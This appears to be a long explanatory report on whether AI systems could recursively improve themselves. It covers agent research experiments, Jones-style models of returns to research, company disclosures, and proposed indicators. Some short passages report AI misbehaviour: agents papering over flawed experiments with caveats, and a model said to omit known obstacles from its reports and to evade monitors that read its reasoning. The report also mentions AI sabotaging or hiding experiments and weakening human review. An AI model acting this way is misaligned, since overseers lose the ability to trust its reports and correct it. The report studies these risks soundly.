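The reviewers still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had begun with ideas much like the original authors' but abandoned them after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other ruled out six approaches within 14 hours and then wrote a paper arguing that the requested kind of method could not exist. AI reviewing tools found many of the flaws that the human experts later raised, but the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. Both finished with more than half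 of their model budget unspent.

Before the main experiments, Kirgis and colleagues had also asked a newer model, Claude Fable 5, to rewrite the scaffold to prevent the mistakes made in the pilot runs. The model made sweeping changes based on single cases, and none of them seemed to address the main problems. The Darwin Gödel Machine had succeeded at a similar job, but it could test each new scaffold on dozens of coding tasks. A research project that takes six days and needs an expert reviewer provides far less feedback.

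Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions. Some of the lead researchers acknowledge that they are known for doubting that a runaway loop is near. The team repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold and saw most of the same failures, although this agent had the opposite budget problem, spending all its money in just over two days. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model.

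It is also unclear how much AI progress depends on this kind of research. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which is the sort of work its models do well. If so, agents could greatly speed up AI development without writing a good conference paper. Kirgis and colleagues accept this possibility and say they don't know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended.

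### Why the gains level off

Cunningham and Shetty compare the pattern to picking apples. A robot that can reach only the lower branches may pick faster and more cheaply than a person, and may even find apples that people have missed. But once it has cleared the lower branches, running it for longer or buying a second one won't help.

In the model, an agent can find only a fraction q of the possible improvements, while people can eventually find all of them. If H and A are the amounts of human and agent work, and h and a are the rates at which they find improvements, then the share left to find is:

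q·e^(−hH − aA) + (1 − q)·e^(−hH)

For example, suppose that there are 100 possible improvements and an agent can find only 40 of them. If it finds half of the remainder of those 40 each week, it will have found 20 after one week, 30 after two and 35 after three, but never more than 40. A person who finds a tenth of all the remaining improvements each week starts more slowly, with 10 in the first week, but overtakes the agent in the fifth.

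A company would therefore use agents first and switch to people when the agents' returns fall below those of people. People then continue at the same proportional rate as before, but from a better starting position. Each new agent produces a one-time jump in progress, whereas the usual models of automated research predict a lasting increase in speed. On a loose reading of the evidence, Cunningham and Shetty estimate that the jump in early 2026 equaled between a week and a month of professional work.

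In the NanoGPT contest, human contestants introduced Muon, a new method for adjusting a model's weights, which cut training time by 21% and has since spread to models with a trillion weights. One AI contribution, by contrast, replaced slow loops with calls to a faster library and saved about 1.2%. In a similar project, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent try about 700 changes to his own training code over two days, and it found about 20 that worked and together saved 11%. Karpathy said that the improvements were real and that he had missed them, but that they were not groundbreaking research.

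The model simplifies by treating each improvement as either within an agent's reach or beyond it, and by assuming that finding one does not affect the chance of finding another. Cunningham and Shetty note that in reality a human discovery can open up new work for agents. In METR's test, the gains of the newer AI models kept growing slowly as spending rose into the thousands of dollars, by roughly the same amount for each doubling. Returns declined steeply, but they did not reach the hard limit that the model predicts.

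### Does each new model reach further?

If a loop levels off because its agent can't find the remaining improvements, a more capable agent should restart it, and the evidence supports this. The Self-Taught Optimizer made progress with GPT-4 but not with GPT-3.5. On the NanoGPT code, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 found nothing, while their successors found improvements that the maintainer would accept. Anthropic's training task is probably the clearest comparison, because each model faces the same test. The average speed-up on that task grew about 17-fold in 11 months.

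Signs of progress in research judgement are weaker. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which its researchers had taken a wrong turn while working with Claude. It showed other Claude models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, rated the suggestion of Opus 4.5 (November 2025) above the researcher's choice in 51% of cases and that of Mythos Preview (April 2026) in 64%. This comparison favours the models, because Anthropic picked moments when the researchers had chosen badly. In 127 other cases where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were rated higher only about 20% of the time.

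None of this shows that the next agents are better because of the agents' own discoveries. Claude now writes most of the code that Anthropic adds to its products and systems, but people and additional chips also contributed to the newer models. For the loop to sustain itself, the improvements that one generation of agents finds must make the next generation capable enough to find even more. Suppose a new agent finds ten improvements that its predecessor missed. If those ten let the next agent find twelve more, progress speeds up, but if they let it find only five, progress fades unless people step in.

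The outcome depends on how many improvements are only slightly too hard for current agents to find, which nobody has measured. Cunningham and Shetty expect the number to vary between kinds of software. Scaffolds are easy to change and test, so agents may find many improvements there without deep insight. Pretraining is harder to improve because a change that works in a small model may fail in a large one, and checking can require an expensive training run.

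## What would an outside observer see?

From outside, a software intelligence explosion could look much like ordinary work at a software company. AI agents would write training code, run experiments, read the results and write more code. The building would hold the same chips as the month before and use about as much electricity.

A hardware boom is much harder to hide than software improving itself. It requires new factories, chip orders and power lines, which suppliers, investors and neighbours notice. Self-improving software produces code changes, experiment logs and new model files, all on the company's own computers. Even a greatly improved model need not take up more storage than the old one.

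Total compute use can stay nearly flat while the research changes substantially. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its newest class of model, Astra, after early signs that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the training work it analysed fell by 59% over the next week, while the allocation to other models rose by 17%. The other models had been using more chips, so their increase offset about 85% of the drop. An outside observer tracking electricity use would have seen almost no change. Here the company was holding back its best model, but electricity use would be equally uninformative if research were speeding up.

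AI that writes code is also a poor sign of a self-improvement loop, because it is now common. *RSI Is the New AGI* (2026) reports that many observers responded to the recent talk of self-improvement by pointing out the gap between agents that carry out engineers' requests and agents that manage the whole effort. An outsider who sees only AI-written code can't tell which kind of agent wrote it.

### What leaks out, and when

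Companies use new models internally before they release them. Anthropic's chart of code written per engineer, for example, separately marks the dates when staff got access to Claude Mythos Preview and when the company announced it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (2026) recounts OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it released in February 2026, had helped to engineer itself, which the model could only have done before it was finished.

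Outsiders can sometimes work out afterwards when a lab's staff got a new model. In September 2026 OpenAI published a chart of how much its median researcher spent on coding agents each day. The programmer Simon Willison noticed that spending stayed around $150 into July and then climbed to about $600 by late August. Willison (2026) guessed that the climb began when staff got the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. This fits OpenAI's own charts, which show Astra in use by late July. Spending could have risen without heavier use, though, if the new model was more expensive.

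The delay was only a few weeks, but that could matter a great deal during an explosion. If progress ran at ten times today's pace, keeping a model internal for two months would hide 20 months of progress at the current rate. A company might also keep its strongest model internal for much longer and sell a cheaper one trained with its help, since chips that serve customers aren't available for research.

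The clearest public signs would come at release, as a sudden jump in ability or a fall in price. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports both. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than September's GPT-6 Astra on a test of multistep professional work, at less than a third of the cost. The price per token fell by only 20%, so most of the saving must have come from elsewhere. OpenAI says the new model needs fewer tokens to do the same work.

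Either a software loop or ordinary human research would produce results like these, and prices also fall when chips get cheaper or a company accepts a smaller profit. The scores also come from OpenAI itself. Several releases, each arriving sooner and improving more than the last, would be better evidence of a loop, provided outsiders knew how much the company's compute had grown over the same period.

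Outsiders would find it harder to see a drop in human approvals. Anthropic already has an automated Claude reviewer read proposed changes to its code before they go in. Anthropic expects human review to slow AI development if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it, which gives any company in a hurry a reason to require less review. Outsiders would find out if the company published its rules, if an employee talked, or if something went wrong that a reviewer should have caught. Employees may also ask for help less often. OpenAI's researchers now post less often in a main internal channel for technical support. Several teams that held office hours for troubleshooting have seen attendance fall, and one has stopped holding them so it can work on other improvements.

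### Hutter's insiders and outsiders

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) imagined a society of intelligent programs living in a virtual world, and compared what they would experience during an intelligence explosion with what the humans outside would see.

In what Hutter called an outward explosion, the programs turn more and more matter into computers. Humans would certainly notice, because they would soon be competing with the machines for resources. In an inward explosion, a fixed amount of matter becomes an ever more efficient computer. At first humans could record events inside and replay them in slow motion, but they would fall further and further behind. Eventually they could measure only rough physical properties. The data might look like random noise, because perfectly compressed information does. Hutter doubted that humans would still connect what they saw with intelligence.

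The programs might not notice an explosion either. If their minds and their whole virtual world ran twice as fast, nothing would seem different to them except that the world outside had slowed down.

A software explosion doesn't quite match either of these, since even Hutter's inward explosion involves building better computers. He considered a virtual society with fixed computing resources and thought an intelligence explosion there "seems implausible", even if the programs improved their algorithms, but he gave little argument for this. Algorithmic efficiency has probably risen several-fold a year since then, which is a reason not to rule out the possibility on his word alone. However, human researchers and a growing stock of chips produced most of that gain.

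Hutter's distinction between speed and intelligence is more useful here. He asked whether a program that gives the same answers as another, only faster, is any more intelligent. Speeding up an agent gives it more time to think about each observation, while speeding up its surroundings gives it more information for each decision. He suspected that both benefits eventually run out.

A company's research loop would speed up unevenly. Suppose an agent spends ten hours deciding what to test and then waits ten hours for the experiment to finish. If better software makes the agent ten times faster but the experiment takes just as long, each round takes 11 hours instead of 20. The agent now spends most of its time waiting, so it could easily notice the change, unlike the inhabitants of Hutter's uniformly accelerated world. It could also use the spare time to think ten times as much about each experiment,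 but that helps only if there is more to learn from the results it already has.

Customers would notice extra speed as quicker or cheaper answers. They would notice extra intelligence when a new model solved problems that the old one failed to solve even with ten times as long. The two can't be sharply separated, because many AI programs give better answers with more compute, as Hutter pointed out.

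His prediction that outsiders would see only noise doesn't fit today's companies well. Their agents write code and reports that people can read, and the staff keep the logs. But staff could have a complete record of the research and still misunderstand how it was going. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's system card, the safety document that accompanies a model. GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than its predecessor to leave out obstacles it knew about when it reported on its work, and in some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

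Hutter also warned that the shape of a graph depends on its scale. Suppose perfect chess scores 1 and successive programs score 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999. Replacing each score I with 1/(1 − I) gives the same programs scores of 10, 100 and 1,000, which grow toward infinity as play approaches perfection. Hutter found the original scale more plausible. A steep curve in a company's report may likewise be due partly to the measure the company chose to plot.

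### What the companies disclose

Most of what outsiders know about the automation of AI research comes from figures that AI companies choose to publish. These figures are informative, but they measure quite different things.

| Figure | Company and date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Over 80% of code | Anthropic, May 2026 | Share of the code merged into the company's codebase that Claude wrote |
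| 8 times as much code | Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | Code merged per day by a typical engineer, compared with 2024 |
| 26% of research work | Anthropic, August 2026 | Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads", with only high-level human supervision |
| 3.1 agent-workdays | OpenAI, mid-August 2026 | Agents' running time, in eight-hour days, for each day of human work in the research organization |
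| Over $600 a day | OpenAI, mid-August 2026 | The median researcher's use of agents, at the prices customers pay |

The 80% figure was in the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025. It measures only who wrote the code, so it leaves out who decided what to write. It is also hard to compare with other companies' figures. Google reports that AI generates half of its new code, and also that almost all of its coding and technical design involves AI "to different degrees". The same work could count as half automated or almost wholly automated, depending on how a company defines automation.

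Anthropic's index of research that Claude leads comes closer to measuring a loop, because it covers whole pieces of work instead of lines of code. Chan and colleagues report that the index rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. People still supervised the work at a high level, and Anthropic's own models did the rating, according to its post on the index. The share could also rise because Claude takes on jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought this would have taken a person four years, so it probably would never have happened without Claude.

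OpenAI's measure of agent-workdays counts running time, so an agent that works all night and fails adds as much to the total as one that succeeds. Agents succeeded more often as the year went on, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed someone to step in at least once. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote.

Based on these measurements, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Under this definition, people still choose the research priorities and judge the results. The disclosure is unusually detailed, as Fortune (2026) noted.

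### A "High" rating for self-improvement

In November 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, while the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol fell short of that level, according to the system card as Mowshowitz quotes it. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports the same rating.

The levels come from OpenAI's rules for dangerous capabilities. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "High" as a capability that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical", the level above it, as one that could open up entirely new routes. Neither definition measures how fast AI research is going.

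OpenAI based the rating on tests that resemble parts of the job. The model had to find out why real OpenAI experiments had failed, write faster kernels for an OpenAI chip, improve a trained model with a limited budget, build models for data-science competitions, and cut the time needed to train a small language model. On the last test, therandomarchivist's blog post *2027* reports that Astra reduced training time by 43% on average and Sol by 15%. All five tests have a fixed goal and a result that someone can check, so they do not show whether Astra could run a research programme.

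The card describes Astra as the first model with this rating that OpenAI has released to the public, which leaves open whether a model used only inside the company reached the level earlier. Infobae adds that before OpenAI let more of its staff use Astra for coding, it checked the model's behaviour, isolated its research environments more thoroughly and built a central system, Control Room, that can stop the model's tasks. Outsiders learned about these precautions when the model was released.

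### Why activity is not progress

Nearly all of these figures measure how much AI systems do, and a large rise in activity can produce a much smaller rise in results. Some of the extra code may be worth less. Even when the code is good, work can be held up while people decide what to build, test the code, integrate it with everything else and approve the release. OpenAI expects the same in its research, with the tasks that are hardest to automate taking up more of people's time and becoming the main bottlenecks. It says the overall pace of progress probably won't rise as fast as its published measures.

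Anthropic's reported gains are smaller when the measure is closer to actual research progress. Its engineers merge eight times as much code as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March 2026, it asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without AI. The median answer was about four times, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR estimated that the pace of improvement in the company's models had only about doubled. These figures cover different periods, so their ratios aren't meaningful, but an observer who read the eightfold rise in code as an eightfold rise in progress would be badly wrong.

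The number of experiments is a better guide than the amount of code, but it also depends on how much compute is available. In August 2026 OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person than at any time since its records began in January 2025, but they also had much more compute. If a company had a fixed number of chips, all in full use, it could run more experiments only by using less compute for each. That would be progress if the smaller experiments were as informative as the old ones.

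### Better indicators

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 indicators that would give a fuller picture. Some come from tests of AI systems or surveys of staff, and others from records a company could keep.

The most telling indicator of a software loop is probably how a company divides its compute among research activities. If it moved chips from other work to running AI researchers, the division would change even if its total compute stayed the same. Another indicator is a list of the actions AI systems may take without human approval. If that list grew from fixing bugs to starting large training runs, people would be giving up control of the loop, and observers could see this before anything went wrong. The proposal also includes software that tracks how researchers spend their time, which could show them moving from writing code to checking it.

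Two of the proposed indicators could miss a software explosion. As AI replaces human researchers, their number should fall and compute's share of research spending should rise. But neither indicator would necessarily change if a company kept the same staff and stock of chips while AI did more and more of the work.

Compute efficiency, the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given score, measures results more directly. It does not show whether people or AI produced them, so it must be read alongside the records of automation. Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend combining indicators to assess safety as well as the speed of progress. For example, they would worry if AI took part in more high-stakes research decisions while people were finding more defects in its work. They also want companies to record how often AI systems sabotage experiments or hide what they have done.

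Companies may not want competitors to see some of these figures, so under the proposal, governments would collect the sensitive ones confidentially and perhaps publish industry-wide totals. Outside researchers could already estimate staff numbers and compute use from public sources.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) raises the problem of how to act on these indicators. None of them has a threshold that marks when automation has gone too far, and some, such as reviews of past defects, reveal a problem only after it has happened. The proposals also don't require evidence that the people in charge understand what they are building before development continues.

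Companies currently choose what to publish. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, an October paper from the research institute RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) looked across the field from AI developers to hardware makers. They found no systematic reporting of how much research AI has automated, how much compute goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much of the improvement in models comes from AI-generated ideas.

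The last of these would be the best evidence of whether AI is driving its own improvement, but it is also the hardest to measure. A new model includes many changes, and a person may have suggested an idea that an agent then reworked and tested. Measuring AI's share would require estimating what each change contributed and deciding how much of the credit belongs to the person and how much to the agent.

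Chan and colleagues find that existing mandatory reporting rules either do not properly cover the use of AI in a company's own research or do not specify which indicators to report. They suggest requiring companies to disclose how they divide research spending among people, compute for experiments and compute to run AI researchers. Economists need those figures to estimate the returns to research effort, which largely determine whether self-improvement speeds up or fades.

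## When does the loop speed up and when does it die out?

When AI systems do the research, every improvement to the software lets the same chips do more research. It also uses up one of the easier ideas, which makes the next improvement harder to find. The loop speeds up if the extra research outweighs the added difficulty, and dies out if it doesn't.

Eth and Davidson illustrate this with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. Two researchers need three months to write six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write 18. Progress slows down even though the workforce keeps doubling.

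Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers, and each later one takes 1.5 times as many as the last. The doublings then take 2 months, 1.5 months, about 1.1 months and so on, and together they take no more than eight months. Research gets harder in both cases. The tipping point comes when each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last, because the workforce has also doubled and so each doubling takes the same time.

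### Jones's equation for ideas

Economists express the same contest in an equation that goes back to Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, a paper about the growth of whole economies. Earlier models implied that a country with more researchers would grow faster. Jones argued that the history of industrialized countries contradicted this, since they had employed more and more researchers without growing any faster. His version allows for ideas becoming harder to find. Applied to AI, with algorithmic efficiency A in place of an economy's technology, it reads:

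dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

The left side is how fast A is rising. On the right, L is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) is a constant for the productivity of a single researcher. The argument depends on the other two constants, λ (lambda) and β (beta).

λ measures how much researchers duplicate each other's work. As Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains, a company that doubles everything it uses to make goods can at least make twice as many, by doing the same thing twice. Two research teams that do the same thing twice have discovered only one thing. If λ is 1, nothing is wasted, and twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only 2^0.6, or about 1.5, times as fast. The equation assumes that this holds for any number of researchers,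 which Trammell doubts.

β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which turns the speed into a percentage growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ × L^λ / A^β

Suppose β is 0.4 and the number of researchers stays the same. Every time A doubles, the growth rate is divided by 2^0.4, or about 1.32, so each doubling takes 32% longer than the one before. If β were zero, ideas would not get harder to find, and the same team could keep doubling A at regular intervals.

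When β is between 0 and 1, the exponent 1−β in the original equation is positive, so a fixed team's absolute gains keep growing, but more slowly than A itself. For example, a team that raises A from 100 to 110 in one year and from 200 to 215 in a later year improves it more the second time, but A's growth rate falls from 10% to 7.5%.

If β is above zero, a fixed number of researchers produces slowing growth. Steady growth requires more and more researchers. In Jones's model they come from a growing population, so he concluded that an economy's long-run growth rate depends on how fast its population grows.

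### When AI does the research

Better technology does not directly create more human researchers. Better AI software, however, lets a company run more AI researchers on the chips it has. If K is the compute that the company uses to run them, the amount of research labour is:

L = K × A

If A doubles, so does the number of AI researchers. Replacing L in Jones's equation with K × A gives:

dA/dt = δ × K^λ × A^λ × A^(1−β) = δ × K^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

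A software intelligence explosion involves no new chips, so K is fixed and δ × K^λ is just a constant number, k. Dividing by A again gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = k × A^(λ−β)

Whether progress speeds up depends on the exponent λ−β. As A rises, its growth rate rises if λ is larger than β, falls if λ is smaller, and stays constant if they are equal. Dividing λ by β gives the returns to research effort, r, so progress speeds up when r is greater than 1. Good's argument is missing this premise, that the research labour each better machine adds must raise the growth rate by more than the growing difficulty lowers it.

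The ratio is useful because researchers can estimate it before AI takes over the work. Suppose a growing staff of human researchers has kept A growing at a constant rate. Since that rate depends on L^λ / A^β, L^λ and A^β must have grown equally fast. When L doubles, both are multiplied by 2^λ, so A is multiplied by 2^(λ/β), which means it doubles r times. If efficiency doubled three times while the research staff doubled twice, r would be 1.5. Under steady growth, cumulative research effort doubles as often as the staff does, so using it instead of staff size gives the same r. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1.

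Ord uses r for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β, rather than for the ratio λ/β. Both exceed 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, so the threshold is the same, but their values can otherwise differ. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, the ratio is 1.5, while Ord's r is 1.2.

### Two worked examples

The growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(λ−β) whenever A doubles, so each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table applies this rule to two sets of made-up values, both starting with a six-month doubling.

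| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 | λ = 0.4, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research effort, r | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.87 times | 1.07 times |
| First doubling | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |
| Second doubling | 5.2 months | 6.4 months |
| Third doubling | 4.5 months | 6.9 months |
| Sixth doubling | 3.0 months | 8.5 months |
| Eleventh doubling | 1.5 months | 12.0 months |
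| Total time for ten doublings | 35 months | 84 months |

When r is 1.5, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before. Even infinitely many doublings then take a finite time, which is the length of the first doubling, 6 months, divided by one minus 0.87. That is about 46 months, so in the model A reaches infinity in just under four years.

Growth accelerates gradually at first. After 23 months A has doubled five times, compared with just under four times if every doubling had taken six months. In the model, A starts to double every day only about a week before the final date, when it is already some 200 billion times its starting value.

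The equation leaves out the time it takes to train a new model, so the 46 months should not be read as a forecast. A company that needs weeks to train each model could not double its efficiency every day. But as Ord points out, an equation that eventually breaks down can still be useful before then. A growing animal population follows an exponential curve until it begins to run short of food. Similarly, an accelerating curve might describe AI progress well across a very wide range of capability before some limit flattens it.

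When r is 0.8, growth slows but never stops. By month 46, when the other example diverges, A has risen about 80-fold, compared with about 200-fold if the doubling time had stayed at six months. Each doubling takes 7% longer than the last, so after ten doublings the doubling time reaches a year.

The value of r determines whether progress speeds up, and the difference between λ and β determines how sharply. For example, r is also 1.5 when λ is 1 and β is about 0.67, so researchers never duplicate work but ideas get harder to find more quickly. Each doubling then takes 79% as long as the last, and the model diverges after 29 months instead of 46. Eth and Davidson leave out duplication in their worked examples, which makes both speed-ups and slowdowns sharper. With r at 3, each of their doublings takes 63% as long as the last, so a doubling time of one month shrinks to less than five days after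 four more doublings.

Growth at a constant rate requires r to be exactly 1, which seems unlikely to happen by chance. Eth and Davidson suggest that people might keep it there. They compare this to the COVID pandemic, when governments imposed restrictions as cases rose and lifted them as cases fell. People might likewise add obstacles to AI research when progress felt too fast and remove them when it felt too slow. A government could also deliberately aim for steady growth.

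### Adding up the feedback paths

The simple model assumes that a 1% gain in efficiency always means 1% more researchers. Cunningham and colleagues use a test that drops this assumption. It relies on elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in an input. When an output depends on a power of an input, the elasticity is the exponent. In Jones's equation, for example, the elasticity of the speed of progress to labour is λ, so if λ is 0.6, 1% more researchers raise that speed by 0.6%.

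Efficiency can affect the speed of further progress in more than one way. Cunningham and colleagues draw a diagram with an arrow for each effect and trace every path that leads from efficiency back to the speed at which efficiency improves. The strength of a path is the product of the elasticities along it. For example, if a 1% rise in efficiency makes the AI 2% more capable, and each 1% rise in capability raises the speed of progress by 0.3%, the path has a strength of 2 × 0.3, or 0.6. The total feedback is the sum of the strengths of all the paths, and progress speeds up if it exceeds 1.

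The threshold is 1 because growth is measured as a percentage. Suppose A rises by 1%. If the monthly gain also rises by 1%, the growth rate stays the same. If the gain rises by 1.2%, the growth rate goes up, and if it rises by 0.9%, the growth rate goes down.

The simple model has two paths. One goes straight from existing efficiency to new improvements, with a strength of 1−β. The other goes from efficiency to the number of AI researchers, with an elasticity of 1, and from there to new improvements, with an elasticity of λ. The sum is 1−β+λ, which is the exponent derived above, and it exceeds 1 when λ exceeds β. In the two worked examples, the totals are:

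- 0.6 + (1 × 0.6) = 1.2, so progress speeds up
- 0.5 + (1 × 0.4) = 0.9, so progress fades

In the general version, the second path runs through the capability of the AI instead of the number of copies. Cunningham and colleagues write the condition as:

(elasticity of progress to efficiency) + (elasticity of capability to efficiency) × (elasticity of progress to capability) > 1

This version covers cases in which efficiency does not translate fully into research labour, such as a training recipe that needs less text but the same size of model. Suppose a 1% gain in efficiency produces only 0.5% more research labour. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, the total is 0.6 + (0.5 × 0.6), or 0.9, so progress fades even though r is still 1.5.

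The loop speeds up when r, multiplied by the percentage increase in research effort from a 1% gain in efficiency, is greater than 1. The simple model assumes that this percentage is 1, so only r matters. In the last example it is 0.5, so the product is 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 and the loop dies out. Other shortages can have the same effect. For example, if research needs more chips for experiments as well as more AI researchers, adding researchers without adding chips raises research effort less than proportionally.

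Another advantage of the general condition is that it doesn't depend on how capability is scored. If a benchmark's makers squared all their scores, a 1% gain in efficiency would raise the score by twice as large a percentage, but each 1% of score would contribute half as much to research, so the product would be the same. Hutter's warning that a curve's shape depends on its scale therefore applies to charts of capability, but not to this test of whether efficiency accelerates.

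The condition also shows how AI's ability to improve algorithms could accelerate while its other abilities do not, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest might happen. Abilities that don't help with AI research don't enter the sum, because improving them doesn't lead to better algorithms. They would accelerate too only if each percentage gain in efficiency kept improving them by nearly as much as the one before.

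### Why full automation is not enough

The total feedback also depends on how much of the research AI does. Suppose that people and AI can do each other's research work equally well and that AI does a third of it. A 1% gain in efficiency then increases total research labour by only a third of 1%. In the first worked example, the total feedback is 0.6 + (1/3 × 0.6), or 0.8, so progress would slow down if nobody hired more people or bought more chips. The total reaches 1 when AI does two thirds of the work and 1.2 when it does all of it. In the second example, even full automation, which makes this path as strong as it can be, brings the total only to 0.9, so progress would still slow down without more people or chips.

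This calculation overstates how much partial automation helps if some tasks, such as choosing which ideas are worth pursuing, can only be done by people. Extra AI labour would mostly be held up by those tasks, and the loop could stay weak until AI can do nearly everything.

The economists Trammell and Korinek similarly find in their review, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, that automating research would speed up a transformation of economic growth but might not cause one by itself. Even researchers who take a software explosion seriously treat the threshold as an open question. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that the software loop alone could sustain accelerating progress at about 50%.

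Full automation would still produce a jump in speed, which is easy to confuse with acceleration. Suppose a company replaces 1,000 human researchers with AI systems equivalent to a million researchers. Even in the fading example, where λ is only 0.4, research would immediately become about 16 times as fast (1,000^0.4). The growth rate would then fall by about 7% with each doubling of efficiency, so it would take about 40 doublings, or a trillion-fold improvement, to return to the original pace. That figure is not realistic, because the software would probably reach limits that the equation leaves out, and λ might not stay at 0.4 with a million researchers. But the example does show that a loop below the threshold can still produce a long burst of very fast progress.

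In a more modest example, Eth and Davidson set r at 0.7 and suppose that full automation has cut the doubling time to one month. Progress then slows, with the next doublings taking 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, but software still becomes about 30 times better in a little under a year. They guess that the best AI systems improve at roughly this rate today with the help of new chips. Anyone planning to pause AI progress by freezing the chip supply would need to account for this.

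A loop above the threshold can also drop below it, because elasticities change. Suppose training a model involves two steps that use 50 units of compute each, and AI can improve only the second. At first, making the second step 1% more efficient makes the whole process 0.5% more efficient. After a ninefold improvement, the second step uses fewer than 6 units out of about 56, and another 1% gain improves the whole by just 0.1%. The total can never fall below the 50 units used by the first step. Progress may therefore accelerate while the second step still matters and then stall, unless AI learns to improve the first step too. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" for this reason.

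### Several loops at once

The discussion so far has assumed that only efficiency accumulates, but the hardware and economic loops make chips and data accumulate too. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of loops in which progress in one field makes research in others more productive. In this model, growth becomes explosive if the technological loops and the economic loop together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

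In a network, a gain can pass through several growing stocks before it returns to efficiency, so adding up the paths from efficiency back to itself is no longer enough. Davidson and colleagues make a table of how strongly each stock affects the growth of every other, and from it calculate a number called the dominant eigenvalue. Growth accelerates if this number is greater than 1.

Cunningham and colleagues account for the economic loops by adding the strengths of the loops through chips and data to that of the software loop, which is r if efficiency translates fully into research effort. If r were 0.8, progress from software alone would fade. If the economic loops added 0.3, the total would be 1.1 and progress would speed up. A software loop that would die out with a fixed stock of chips could therefore still be part of an explosion in which that stock grows.

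Whether the loop speeds up or dies out also depends on links between companies. The equations above describe a single research effort, but AI companies hire each other's staff, read each other's papers and sometimes use the same models. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models these links with a reproduction number like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. It measures how much new research capability a gain eventually generates, compared with the forces that make gains die away.

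Suppose there are two similar companies, and a gain at either one generates 0.6 times as much new capability at that company and 0.5 times as much at its rival. Neither company could keep the process going alone, because 0.6 is below 1. Across both companies, however, each gain generates 1.1 times as much new capability, so gains build on each other. Someone who measured the loop only inside each company could therefore find that it fades in every one and wrongly conclude that it fades across the industry. The threshold of 1 here differs slightly from the one for r, because it marks where gains stop dying away, which is not necessarily where growth accelerates.

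## What do the measurements say about the strength of the loop?

Nobody has yet run AI research without human researchers, so estimates of the loop's strength rely on indirect evidence, namely how much software improved in the past as more people worked on it and how much today's models speed up the people who build them. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues combined the two and estimated that the loop is a little over half as strong as it needs to be to sustain itself. Their result depends on a few very uncertain numbers, and two months later METR reported that progress at Anthropic had about doubled in speed.

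### Returns in older software

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) estimates r, the returns to research effort, for five kinds of software. In image recognition, for example, algorithms doubled in efficiency about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. If research effort in the field doubled every 12 or 13 months, r was about 1.4.

That is also the central estimate from the full statistical analysis, which measured effort by the number of researchers. The table gives the results for four of the five kinds of software, using the central estimates that Eth and Davidson report.

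| Software | Central estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (amount of practice needed) | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles (SAT) | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

All four central estimates are above 1, the value at which the loop would start to speed up, but only the interval for logic puzzles lies entirely above it. The interval for reinforcement learning is so wide that doubling the research effort might improve the software by anywhere from a little over a third to nearly 13-fold.

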